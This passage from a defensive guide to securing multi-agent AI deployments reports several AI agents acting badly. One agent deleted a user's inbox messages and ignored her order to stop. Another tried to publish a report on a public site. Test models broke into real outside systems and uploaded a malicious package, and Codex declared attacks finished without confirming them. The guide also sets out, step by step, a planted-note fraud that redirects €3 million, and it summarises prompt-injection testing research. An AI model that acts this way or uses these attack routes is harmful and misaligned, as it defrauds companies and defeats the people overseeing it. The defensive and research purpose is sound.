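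### The two-agent theft

On its own, the invoice agent could empty the €3 million account overnight, but it could send the money only to accounts the company already had on file. The supplier-records agent cannot make payments.

| | Invoice agent alone | Supplier-records agent alone | Both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect a supplier's payments | Can only propose it | Can only approve a proposal | Yes |
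| Send money | Yes, to accounts on file | No | Yes, to the thief's account |
| Worst result for the €3 million | Suppliers receive money they are not owed, and the company probably recovers most of it | The money stays in the account | The thief receives it, and the company probably loses most of it |

A search of the joint states finds a quicker version of the theft by planted note, in six calls:

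1. The invoice agent reads the thief's email, which gives a new account number for a supplier and says that accounts staff have confirmed it by phone.
2. It saves a note that the change is confirmed.
3. It proposes the new account number.
4. The supplier-records agent reads the note.
5. It approves the change.
6. The invoice agent pays the supplier, and the money goes to the thief.

Every call is within the permissions of the agent that makes it. The thief needs to redirect only one supplier's payments, because the payment system doesn't limit how many payments a supplier can receive. If the approval came through by 18:00, the thief could have the whole €3 million by 23:00 and move it before anyone arrived at work.

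The company could no longer count on suppliers to return the money. It might get some back if a bank froze the thief's account in time, but it would still owe its suppliers for any genuine invoices paid into that account.

The supplier-records agent gives its approval under a separate credential, but its only evidence is the invoice agent's notes. The approval is therefore not an independent decision of the kind that OpenAI's maximum completed effect depends on, and the company's threat model should treat it as a step the attacker can complete.

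### Influence graphs

This theft is fairly easy to see because the company has only two agents. Three papers from July and August 2026 describe methods that could help with larger systems, though none reports a trial in a working company.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) represents the agents as points in a diagram. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second can read. Agents that can message each other directly get arrows in both directions, because even a reply to a request may contain planted text.

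An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it is allowed to do, plus everything allowed to the agents it can reach by following the arrows. The invoice agent's effective autonomy therefore includes approving bank details. The definition is deliberately pessimistic, because an arrow shows only that one agent could influence another, not that it could command it.

Parisel then looks for three patterns:

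- **Authorization composition:** an agent that can approve an action also influences the agent that will carry it out.
- **Decision manipulation:** an agent that needs approval can influence the agent that grants it.
- **Cross-domain composition:** influence links parts of the company that its policy says should stay separate.

The example theft is a case of decision manipulation. The invoice agent needs approval to change where a payment goes, and it writes the notes that the approving agent reads.

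A large company would have too many arrows to examine, so Parisel keeps only those that reach a chosen threshold. The calculation uses a tree of the company's departments. For two different resources, the distance is

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both, and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. An arrow that comes from a shared resource gets the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. In Parisel's worked example, finance and engineering belong to a unit at depth 1. With a multiplier of 1.75, the distance between their resources is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219, which is also the chosen threshold.

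With that threshold, the invoice agent's company would miss the theft if everything its two agents use belonged to a finance department at depth 2. The distance would then be at most 2 × 1/32, or about 0.063, so the analysis would discard the arrow between them. Parisel lets each company choose its threshold. A small company could set it to zero and examine every arrow, but a large one would have to choose between a long list of warnings and the risk of missing fraud within a single department.

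The model also does not account for the order of events, and its sensitivity labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not financial loss. Parisel demonstrates the model on an invented company and leaves evaluating the accuracy of its warnings to future work.

### The containment theorem

Some agents delegate parts of a task to other agents, which may delegate again. Muruaga proves that, under certain conditions, the potential damage does not grow as the work passes down the chain.

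In the theorem, an agent can still reach a resource if the resource is within the agent's permitted scope and its harm score is no greater than the agent's remaining budget. That budget is the agent's ceiling minus the harm already counted along the chain. According to the theorem, an agent can reach only resources that the agent above it could also reach.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- Software outside the model sets each agent's scope, which includes only what both the delegating agent and the new agent's role permit.
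- Budget ceilings can stay the same or fall along the chain, but never rise.
- Each agent inherits the amount already spent.
- Everyone in the chain uses the same harm score for a given resource.
- The attacker has not compromised the software that enforces these rules.

When an agent delegates a task, the new agent has to inherit the harm already counted against the first agent's ceiling. Otherwise, delegating could increase the possible damage. Suppose a coordinating agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.6 of it. With 0.4 left, it can still reach a mailbox with a harm score of 0.2, but not a customer database with a score of 0.5. It then delegates to an agent with a ceiling of 0.8. If the new agent inherits the 0.6, it has 0.2 left and can reach only the mailbox. If its count starts from zero, it can reach the database, which the coordinating agent could not.

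Muruaga tested the software in 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and all gave the expected result. But the theorem does not apply to the example theft, because neither of the company's agents delegates to the other. The company gave each agent its permissions, and one agent influences the other through the notes.

A second theorem covers outcomes that require at least one specific pair of action types, such as reading confidential data and sending it outside. If the company bans such a pair for every outcome it wants to prevent, no sequence of allowed actions can produce any of those outcomes. For this to hold, the list of banned pairs must be complete and must not change during a session, and the software must check actions one at a time.

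The protection depends heavily on the list being complete. In 544 data theft cases from a public benchmark, the full list blocked every attack, but removing a single pair let 39.9% succeed. All the benchmarks were synthetic. The software also keeps its record of past actions only for the current session, so an attacker who reads data in one session and sends it in another gets through, as Muruaga confirmed. A thief who plants a note three weeks before using it would benefit from the same gap.

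### Minimal cut sets

Once a team has found the routes to a harm, it needs to know which conditions it could remove to block all of them. A cut set is a group of conditions whose removal blocks every known route. It is minimal if the team could not leave any condition out of the group and still block them all. (Engineers who draw fault trees use the same term for a smallest set of failures that together cause an accident.)

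*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) applies the idea to a hidden destructive rule that many agents carry and that a later message activates. The rule might be in a component from the start, enter an agent's memory after release, or spread from one agent to another. Deleting the message leaves the rule in memory, and replacing the model does not remove a malicious skill, so the defender needs controls that together cover all three routes. The analysis is theoretical, and Matsuoka found no public report, as of August 5, 2026, of an incident that followed the whole sequence.

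*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence for a related idea. It tests software that checks each tool call just before it runs, tries to cut the paths by which untrusted text could have influenced the call, and compares the call's effects with what the user authorised. On eight benchmarks, the software had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. But when the researchers removed parts of the system in turn, most of the security benefit came from checking effects, so the results are weaker evidence for the value of cutting the paths.

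The team might begin with two routes to the theft. In one, the thief emails the invoice agent. In the other, a supplier's draft contract contains the false confirmation and the new account number.

| Condition | Email route | Contract route |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice agent reads email from outsiders | Needed | Not needed |
| The invoice agent reads documents that suppliers drafted | Not needed | Needed |
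| The invoice agent can propose new bank details | Needed | Needed |
| The supplier-records agent approves changes on the strength of the notes | Needed | Needed |
| Payments go to a newly approved account without another check | Needed | Needed |

The four minimal cut sets are each of the last three conditions alone and the first two together. Removing the first two would stop the agent from reading invoices and contracts, so the practical choice is to remove one of the last three.

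None of those three cuts would stop the invoice agent from emailing the contracts to a stranger or overpaying genuine suppliers, so the team has to repeat the exercise for each harm on its list. A cut also blocks only the routes the team has found. If a clerk who relied on the same notes could also approve changes, stopping the supplier-records agent from approving them would not prevent the theft.

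## Set limits that hold even if the model is deceived

The two-agent theft depends on the supplier-records agent approving a change based on the notes. The company could instruct that agent to approve changes only with reliable confirmation, but a thief who can plant a false confirmation could still get the change approved. An independent limit is a restriction enforced outside the model, so it holds whatever an attacker has led the model to believe.

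### Why an instruction is not a limit

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in the agent's context, and nothing in the mail system required confirmation before a deletion.

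OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and gives the example of a programming agent asked to fix a bug. The code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. Whether or not the agent obeys, the repository's rules block both changes, and the agent's credential allows it to propose a fix but not to merge one. The agent could still waste time or propose something harmful, but the harm would not reach the finished product.

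OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, because fewer routes can bypass it there. A payment limit in the invoice agent's harness covers only the payments that pass through that harness. A limit in the payment system also covers payments made by a second agent, or by the same agent through a browser. A limit at the bank still holds if an attacker has altered the payment system.

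However, a control close to the effect has less information about an action's purpose. A bank can add up payments, but it cannot tell whether the goods arrived. OpenAI therefore recommends several layers of control and distinguishes enforced controls from advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews proposed actions. An advisory check can flag doubtful cases, but it should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

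### Removing actions from the tool list

The simplest limit is to leave dangerous actions out of the tools the harness will run. Clinton says administrators of Anthropic's enterprise products can switch off individual actions within a connected service, for everyone or for one group of staff, so that an agent can, for example, read and search files but not delete them. If an agent handles email and also reads web search results, Clinton recommends letting it write drafts but not send them.

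If the company did this with the invoice agent, the agent could no longer email every supplier's contract to a stranger. But an employee would have to send each routine reply, which is a considerable drawback because the agent works through the night.

An agent that lacks a particular action may still get the same result by another route. Anthropic's incident-response agent had no tool for changing code. After the model upgrade in November 2025, it found the cause of a fault while no human was present and used Slack, a workplace chat service, to ask another agent to write the fix. A person reviewed the change before it went live, and Anthropic now uses this arrangement regularly. But a team that removes an action from one agent also has to check which other agents that agent can ask to do it.

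The team also needs an accurate list of the tools that can perform the action. Yan built software that uses a language model to sort tools by their consequences, so that a user can ban a whole category, such as deleting things. In a simulation, the software failed to block 14% of the tools in the banned category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. For the worst actions, a person should check the list tool by tool.

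### Restricting outbound traffic

An egress allowlist is a list of the outside destinations an agent's environment may contact. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, a server that forwards requests only to those destinations. The agent's environment must not be able to reconfigure or bypass the proxy. Clinton considers this the strongest control against prompt injection, because an attacker who has deceived the agent still has to get the data out. The allowlist prevents the agent from sending private data to the attacker's own server, including by hiding it in a web address.

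An allowlist does not stop an agent from disclosing data through a permitted destination that outsiders can also read. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A separate check blocked the attempt. An allowlist might not have blocked it, because many programming agents need access to such sites for ordinary work.

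Email raises the same difficulty, because the company's mail server has to be on the list and will deliver a message to anyone. The invoice agent would also need a limit on recipients, such as only the addresses in the supplier database. A thief who had taken over a supplier's email account could still receive the contracts.

How much a strict allowlist limits an agent depends on the agent's job. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar says a strict list directly conflicts with the usefulness of an agent that does research or tries new services, and that someone has to maintain the list. McKerchar suggests only logging traffic at first, then adding alerts for large uploads and newly registered sites. The invoice agent has no reason to browse the web, so a short list would limit it little.

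### Keeping credentials outside the agent's environment

Clinton's rule is that the environment an agent runs in should never hold a credential worth stealing. Each remote session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that exists only for that session. When the agent calls a connected service, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real credential to the request. An attacker who took control of the sandbox could not copy the credential and use it elsewhere later.

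The attacker could still misuse the credential through the agent while the session lasted. McKerchar also points out that if the agent writes the whole request, including the address, an attacker may get it to address the request to their own server. A carelessly built proxy would then attach the credential and send it to the attacker.

McKerchar's remedy is a sealed tool. The agent chooses the tool and supplies a few values, such as a supplier number and an amount. A separate program then builds the request and sends it to a fixed address. The agent cannot improvise, because someone has to define every operation in advance. McKerchar found no single project that fully provides this and suggests that companies start with their three to five most sensitive systems.

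### Permissions that expire with the task

A permission can also be limited to one task. In OpenAI's description, giving an agent a task creates a token that records who asked for the work and what the agent may do. The harness exchanges that token for narrower, short-lived credentials. If the task turns out to need more access, the agent has to stop and obtain a new grant. A token for processing approved invoices would not have covered the subscription renewal in OpenAI's earlier example.

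Limiting an agent's permissions to its task blocks unrelated actions, but it does not prevent harm within the task. How much harm remains possible depends largely on where the details of the permission come from. If the company's software permits one payment of €4,200 because staff approved an order for that amount, a deceived agent cannot pay more. If the software permits the same payment because the agent read the figure in an email, a thief who wrote the email can set the limit.

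These limits interrupt work, since agents often find useful steps that nobody foresaw. Even when access expires, operators still need a way to stop the agent. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave a token valid if another service already holds it, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already running. People responding to an incident need to be able to both revoke credentials and stop running work.

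### Caps on amount and rate

A cap limits the total an agent can spend, send or change in a given period. It works equally well against a thief, a misread invoice and an agent that keeps resubmitting payments, because it does not depend on why the agent acts.

A cap adds a third figure to the earlier formula for an agent's worst total. If *C* is the cap for each period and *n* is the number of periods that fall, wholly or partly, before anyone intervenes, then

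W = min(r × t × a, n × C, B).

As before, *r* is the number of calls per hour, *t* the number of hours, *a* the largest amount per call and *B* the total available. People easily overlook *n*, but it matters because an attacker can use up a daily cap just before midnight and again just after.

Caps protect money better than secrets. A limit of 20 contracts a day would slow the theft of the whole folder, but a competitor might want only one contract. The main drawback is that genuine work above the cap has to wait for a person to approve it. An attacker could also use up the allowance on false invoices, so that real suppliers go unpaid.

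### Delays and undo

A delay leaves time to cancel an action before it takes effect. A mail system might hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, or a payment system might hold the first payment to a new account for two days. This prevents any harm that someone would notice in that time, but it also makes every genuine recipient wait.

Delaying a payment helps only if someone checks it before the delay ends. A 48-hour hold that starts at 18:00 on Friday ends on Sunday evening, before anyone at the company returns to work. The hold should count only working hours, or continue until a named person has looked at the payment.

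Undo reverses an action after it has taken effect. The system keeps an earlier version, or moves deleted items to a holding area from which staff can restore them. The agent must not be able to empty that area or alter the saved copies. Waghmare and Sufi found that undo can erase a colleague's later changes. It also cannot take back information that an outsider has already read.

### Human approval

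An approval step pauses an action until a person allows it. It can stop any harmful action, including actions too varied for a fixed rule, but only if the approver recognises the harm. Meta's Rule of Two requires this kind of supervision for agents such as the invoice agent. Approval also slows the work, since an agent that needs it at 19:00 may have to wait until morning.

Asking a person to approve every action is impractical, so most designs sort actions first. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage design in which software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by whether anyone could undo them and how much damage a mistake would do.

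The approval also has to be secure. McKerchar recommends having the approver confirm each request on their own device, for example with a fingerprint, and making each approval valid only for that request, so that the agent cannot forge an approval or reuse an old one. McKerchar would apply the same procedure to any change to the agent's tools, credentials or network rules, since such a change could remove the other limits.

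#### Approval fatigue

People who receive many permission requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests. That alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they examine plans much more closely than permission requests.

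Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting real code.

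An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. Anthropic has made it the default for individual and team customers. The classifier catches more than a tired person does, but it missed about one dangerous command in nine, so it cannot guarantee that a particular action never happens. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

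Some users avoid permission requests altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to do this. One is a sandbox, which is safe but needs new settings for each added capability. The other is an option that turns off all permission requests, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in that mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions were approved automatically. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, it might show a command that runs a script but not what the script would do.

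*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise attributes some repeated approvals to fatigue and pressure to deliver. It also describes an interviewee who turned down several requests, after which the agent tried another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent still respected the boundary.

In Yan's experiment, 113 people who did not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the actions that went beyond the request. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and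 they approved 66.8% of the actions outside the task that the assistant asked them about.

The extra actions were fairly mild, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, and some participants may have welcomed them. Yan also recruited some people only for the standing-rules group, so the comparison was not fully random. Still, an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so a company that wants a firm limit has to choose "never" for at least some actions.

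#### What an approver needs to see

OpenAI says an approver should see the proposed effect, the resource it would change and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which those details are not enough. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so to spot the problem the approver would need to know how the agent made the file.

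In one study, 80 volunteers each used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
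| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to explain the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed the user's restriction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and a statement that the file came from raw invoice data, linked to the logged events behind it. The facts came from monitoring software rather than the agent's own account, which matters because a deceived agent gives a misleading explanation, as in the attacks by Choi and colleagues.

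Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the relevant facts. The study was too small to show that the last screen was better than the log. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either one. Approvers at work would see attacks much less often than the volunteers did, and would probably be less alert.

Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software handle the cases it can decide and sending the uncertain ones to people. When their monitoring software blocked suspicious actions without asking anyone, completed attacks fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs on one agent and from 58 to 7 on another. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate runs out of 120. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that the reviewer's screen also show whether anyone could undo the action.

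### Plans fixed before the agent reads untrusted data

The controls described so far restrict what a deceived agent can do. Another approach keeps outside text from choosing the agent's actions in the first place. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in their 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe how it works:

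1. One model reads only the user's request and turns it into a program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
2. A second model reads the untrusted content and extracts values from it, such as the amount on an invoice. It cannot call tools or change the program.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks each tool call against rules written for that tool.

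A command planted in an email cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never sees the email. A false value can still get through if the rules allow it. Choi and colleagues tested several defences against data injections, including three versions of CaMeL. The two weaker versions let about a quarter of the attacks succeed, because the second model extracted the attacker's values. One of them had rules on where data could go, but a bug erased the record of a value's origin when the second model extracted it. Only the strict version, which also tracks cases in which an untrusted value decides whether a step runs, stopped every attack. But it completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as an agent with no added defence.

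#### Agents that keep data between requests

SPA, published in August 2026, extends this approach to agents that save results for later. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to find a supplier's invoice and remember the details, then on Tuesday asks it to pay that invoice, which contains an attacker's account number. If the planning model could read the saved invoice on Tuesday, the planted text could influence it then, even if it hadn't on Monday.

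SPA shows the planning model a description of each saved item, such as "details of the invoice", but never its contents. The model writes one complete plan for each request before any tool runs and cannot revise it afterwards. The software retrieves the item's contents only while carrying out the plan.

Each value has two labels, one for confidentiality (C) and one for integrity (I), meaning how far the system trusts it. In simplified notation, a value may pass from a source s to a destination d only if

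C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(s) ≥ I(d).

The first condition keeps private data out of less protected places, and the second keeps untrusted data out of actions that require trusted data. When the agent combines values, the result gets the highest confidentiality label and the lowest integrity label among them. A summary of a stranger's email is therefore as untrusted as the email. Saved values keep their labels, and the software checks the whole plan against both conditions before running any of it.

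Girrens and Wang tested SPA with the small model GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 simulated workplace tasks. They also split the tasks into series of linked requests. Each setting had 949 attack runs.

| | Single requests | Linked requests |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, fixed plan only | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Successful attacks, fixed plan and label checks | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, fixed plan only | 53.0% | 62.5% |
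| Ordinary tasks completed, fixed plan and label checks | 29.0% | 35.3% |

The label checks prevented very few attacks and cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. That comparison probably understates their value, because the attacks were planted commands, which a fixed plan already handles well. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the test only weakly covers delayed attacks through saved data. The checks matter more against false values, and the results on CaMeL are better evidence for that use.

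#### False facts and ordinary work

These designs can stop false facts as well as planted commands, but only by keeping untrusted values out of sensitive actions, not by checking whether the values are true. In Girrens and Wang's example, SPA would reject the payment whether the account number in the invoice belonged to the attacker or the supplier. It would accept the attacker's number if someone had already approved it and entered it in a database the system trusts.

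That explains much of the lost work. With label checks on, SPA rejected about 53% of plans for single requests, typically because an action that required trusted data would have used an untrusted tool result. It would often reject the invoice agent's plans for the same reason, since the amount of every payment comes from a stranger's email. SPA sets one trust requirement for all of a tool's inputs, so it could not accept the amount from an invoice while requiring the account number to come from the database. Girrens and Wang suggest separate requirements for each input, or explicit checks that raise a value's level of trust. For example, the company might use ordinary software to compare the amount with the contract price.

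Slanted content is harder to deal with. Qu and colleagues rate CaMeL as fully protecting the choice of actions and the flow of data, but not the agent's judgment, because the agent still has to read the material it is judging. CaMeL also assumes the tools are trustworthy, and someone has to write rules for each new tool. According to McKerchar, no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL when the article appeared. Most companies will have to rely on the simpler controls for now.

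### The invoice agent with a cap and a human approver

The company has its bank limit the invoice agent's payments to €50,000 a day, and has an employee approve new bank details instead of the supplier-records agent. The invoice agent can still propose a change, but the employee is supposed to phone the supplier, using a number from the company's own files, before approving it.

The approval is now an independent decision, as long as the employee makes the call and does not rely on the agent's notes. Suppliers seldom change banks, so the employee should be less prone to fatigue than a programmer who approves commands all day. But the employee could still be deceived. A thief might have persuaded a colleague to update the supplier's phone number a month earlier, or the employee might be busy and accept a note saying that the accounts department had already called. The company therefore also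 works out what happens if the employee approves a fraudulent change.

Suppose the employee approves the thief's account on Friday afternoon, and the agent has made no other payments that day. Staff leave at 18:00 and return at 08:00 on Monday. The daily cap resets at midnight.

| Period | Most the thief can receive |
|---|---|
| Friday, 18:00 to midnight | €50,000 |
| Saturday | €50,000 |
| Sunday | €50,000 |
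| Monday, midnight to 08:00 | €50,000 |
| Total | €200,000 |

The worst case is €200,000, because the absence includes parts of four calendar days, each with its own €50,000 cap. The thief would need 20 payments of €10,000. An ordinary weeknight includes parts of only two days, so the thief could take up to €100,000. If the bank instead applied the cap to any 24-hour period, the weekend figure would fall to €150,000, since the thief could take the full €50,000 on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings but would then have to wait until Monday evening.

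Before the changes, the thief could have taken the whole €3 million in one night. If the employee is not deceived, the agent can still overpay genuine suppliers by up to €200,000, most of which the company should recover. All these figures assume that the bank enforces the cap as agreed, which the company still has to test.

The changes also cause delays and extra work for staff. When genuine invoices total more than €50,000 in a day, those over the limit have to wait or staff have to pay them. A supplier that changes banks on a Friday evening will not have its new details approved until Monday at the earliest.

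Neither change affects the agent's worst disclosure. Preventing that would require a separate limit on what the agent can send or to whom.

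## Test the limits and learn from incidents

The company's worst case of €200,000 over a weekend depends on its bank refusing any payment that would take the invoice agent past €50,000 in a day. The bank has agreed to do this, but nobody at the company has yet seen it refuse a payment.

A team can test an agent in two ways. In a deception test, testers plant misleading text in the agent's sources and count how often the model acts on it. In a limit test, they assume that an attacker has already deceived the model and check whether the limits outside it still prevent the harm.

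Testing whether an agent can be deceived reveals little about whether the limits on it work. Suppose a model acts on planted text in 2% of attempts. In the other 98%, it never requests the harmful payment, so the bank has nothing to refuse. Testers would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of testing the bank's payment cap even once. A team that stopped after 20 harmless attempts might conclude that the cap had worked when the model had ignored the text.

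### Making the harmful calls directly

Testers can run a limit test without the model. They go through the list of the agent's worst actions and issue each tool call themselves, as a fully deceived agent would.

1. They choose a harmful action and write down beforehand what should happen at the affected system.
2. They make the call through the agent's harness, using the agent's credential and network. An administrator's login might be subject to different rules.
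3. They make a similar but harmless call, which should succeed. If a €10 payment fails too, the harmful one may have failed only because the credential had expired.
4. They check the effect at the affected system. The tool's reply is not enough, because a payment service might return an error after the money has left, or report success for a payment that the bank later rejects.
5. They repeat the attempt by every other route to the same effect, such as a second agent or a logged-in browser.

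The company can register a second account of its own as a test supplier and send real payments to it on a day when no invoices are due. Experimenting on a copy of the payment software would be safer, but it would not show how the real bank behaves.

| Call | Expected effect | Where testers check |
|---|---|---|
| Pay €10,001 | No money moves | The bank's transaction list |
| Pay €10,000 six times in one day | Five payments arrive and the sixth does not | The receiving account |
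| Pay €10,000 just after the following midnight | The payment arrives, because the cap has reset | The receiving account |
| Approve new bank details with the supplier-records agent's credential | The account number stays the same | The supplier database |
| Email an invented contract to an outside address | The email arrives, because the agent can write to anyone | The outside mailbox |

The payment after midnight tests the assumption behind the €200,000 worst case. If the bank refuses it, the cap probably applies to any 24-hour period, and the worst case is lower. Testers should also find out what the bank applies the cap to. If it applied the cap to each credential separately, and the company gave the agent a new credential for every task, each task would have its own €50,000 cap.

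Testers could easily leave out the attempt to approve bank details, because an employee now does this. But someone still has to remove the old permission from the supplier-records agent. If the agent's credential still allows this, a planted note could redirect a supplier's payments without the employee seeing the proposed change.

Testers can use the email to find out whether the disclosure appears in the logs and whether anyone responds.

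A limit test can show that new bank details take effect only after the employee approves them, but not whether the employee will phone the supplier first. Testers have to submit a false proposal to find that out. The result is a rate, as it is when testing a model, and a company whose suppliers seldom change banks will have few chances to measure it under realistic conditions.

Testers are unlikely to think of every route to the harm, so they can also give a capable model the agent's tools in a test copy and openly ask it to cause the harm. The model may attack anything it can reach, so the team must first confirm that the copy isn't connected to real systems.

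### Searching the code for attack paths

A limit enforced outside the model is still software and can have bugs, as one version of CaMeL did. A team with an agent's source code can search it for these bugs before release.

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) automates this search with two agents. The Analyzer Agent reads the code and looks for paths from data an attacker could control to sensitive operations, such as changing a file, running a command or calling a privileged service. For each path, it records where the data enters, which operation it could reach, the code that connects them and the conditions that must hold.

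The Exploiter Agent then tests these paths on an isolated copy of the running program. It can use only the routes open to a real attacker, such as an uploaded file or a document the program retrieves. If an attempt fails, the agent revises it based on the program's response and tries again.

A separate program, the verifier, decides whether an attack has worked by inspecting the target for the specified harm. Neither agent makes this decision, because an agent can declare its work complete without a confirmed attack. In the researchers' comparison runs, Codex did this in 92 of 216 runs, and in 88 of those 92 it had not used up its budget.

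Liang and colleagues built a test set of 72 publicly known vulnerabilities from 12 open-source agent projects. In 59, the attack enters directly, for example through a user's query, and in the other 13 it arrives indirectly, in data that the agent later reads. AgentXploit and Codex both ran on the same model, GPT-5.1-Codex, and the figures below are averages over three runs.

| | Direct | Indirect | All |
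|---|---|---|---|
| AgentXploit found the path in the code | 74.6% | 59.0% | 71.8% |
| AgentXploit carried out the attack after researchers described the vulnerability | 91.5% | 71.8% | 88.0% |
| AgentXploit found the path and carried out the attack | 59.3% | 59.0% | 59.3% |
| Codex did both, with its usual budget | 40.7% | 28.2% | 38.4% |
| Codex did both, with as large a budget as AgentXploit | 48.0% | 38.5% | 46.3% |

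Most failures came from missing the attack path rather than failing to exploit it. In the first run, AgentXploit failed on 29 vulnerabilities, and in 20 of those cases the Analyzer Agent had not found the path. Codex also missed paths. In one case, it opened the relevant file but did not connect the flaw to the data an attacker could control.

One project accounts for 22 of the 72 vulnerabilities, and both systems did better on it than on the rest. Of the other 50, AgentXploit succeeded on 48% in the first run and Codex on 28%. Some of these public vulnerabilities may also have been in the model's training data. To check whether it was relying on familiar names, the researchers renamed functions, removed comments and moved files in 20 cases. The share of paths found fell only slightly, from 71.7% to 68.3%.

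Someone also has to check the reports for false alarms. Of five paths the Analyzer Agent reported in one project, two were vulnerabilities of the kind the researchers were looking for, one was a different security problem and two were false alarms. Across all the projects, the system also found eight real vulnerabilities that were not in the test set.

An attack that AgentXploit confirms is strong evidence of a fault. But it missed about four in ten known vulnerabilities, so a clean report is weak evidence of safety. A company that rents its agent may not have the source code for AgentXploit to search. The test set covers faults within single projects, so the results do not show whether AgentXploit would find the two-agent theft, in which every program works as intended.

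The Exploiter Agent can also run deception tests. Liang and colleagues tried it against GPT-4.1 agents on AgentDojo, where the places an attacker can write to are already known. Handwritten attacks succeeded 41.5% of the time, those from an earlier automated system 52.7%, and the Exploiter Agent's 79.2% after up to 50 rounds of revision. All three methods faced the same model and tasks, so a low rate in a company's own deception test may only mean that its testers gave up early.

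A team also can't rely on users to notice a successful attack. In seven cases, the researchers sent the program three ordinary requests before the attack and three afterwards, and all of them worked. This is a small check, but it shows that an agent can cause serious harm while still handling ordinary requests.

### Incidents that exposed false assumptions

Testers check for the harms a team has listed, and that list depends on assumptions about the agent and its surroundings. Four incidents show how those assumptions can fail.

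#### A model upgrade at Anthropic

Before Anthropic deployed the incident-response agent that later asked another agent to write a fix, its security team asked the four review questions about it. According to Clinton, the agent had three tools, which let it read production logs that contained no personal data, use Slack, and draft a report after the incident. The worst outcome the team could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted Slack channel.

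When the agent later asked for the fix, it was running on Claude Opus 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4, with the same tools, permissions and prompts. It never exceeded those permissions. The original list was based on the assumption that the agent's abilities would stay the same, so it did not cover what a Slack message to another agent could cause.

Clinton estimates that the worst result of the new behaviour is an uploaded code change that contains a production log line. That estimate depends on a human reviewer rejecting any harmful change, so the team needs to test the review along with the agent's other limits.

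#### A simulation connected to the internet

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

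The testers had assumed that the test environment was isolated. An attack inside a sealed simulation harms nobody, so its worst-case list can leave out outside systems. If the model has an internet connection, the list has to include any system it might be able to break into.

The models' own judgment did not make up for the error. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, although it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. The testers' statement probably made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat any target as permitted.

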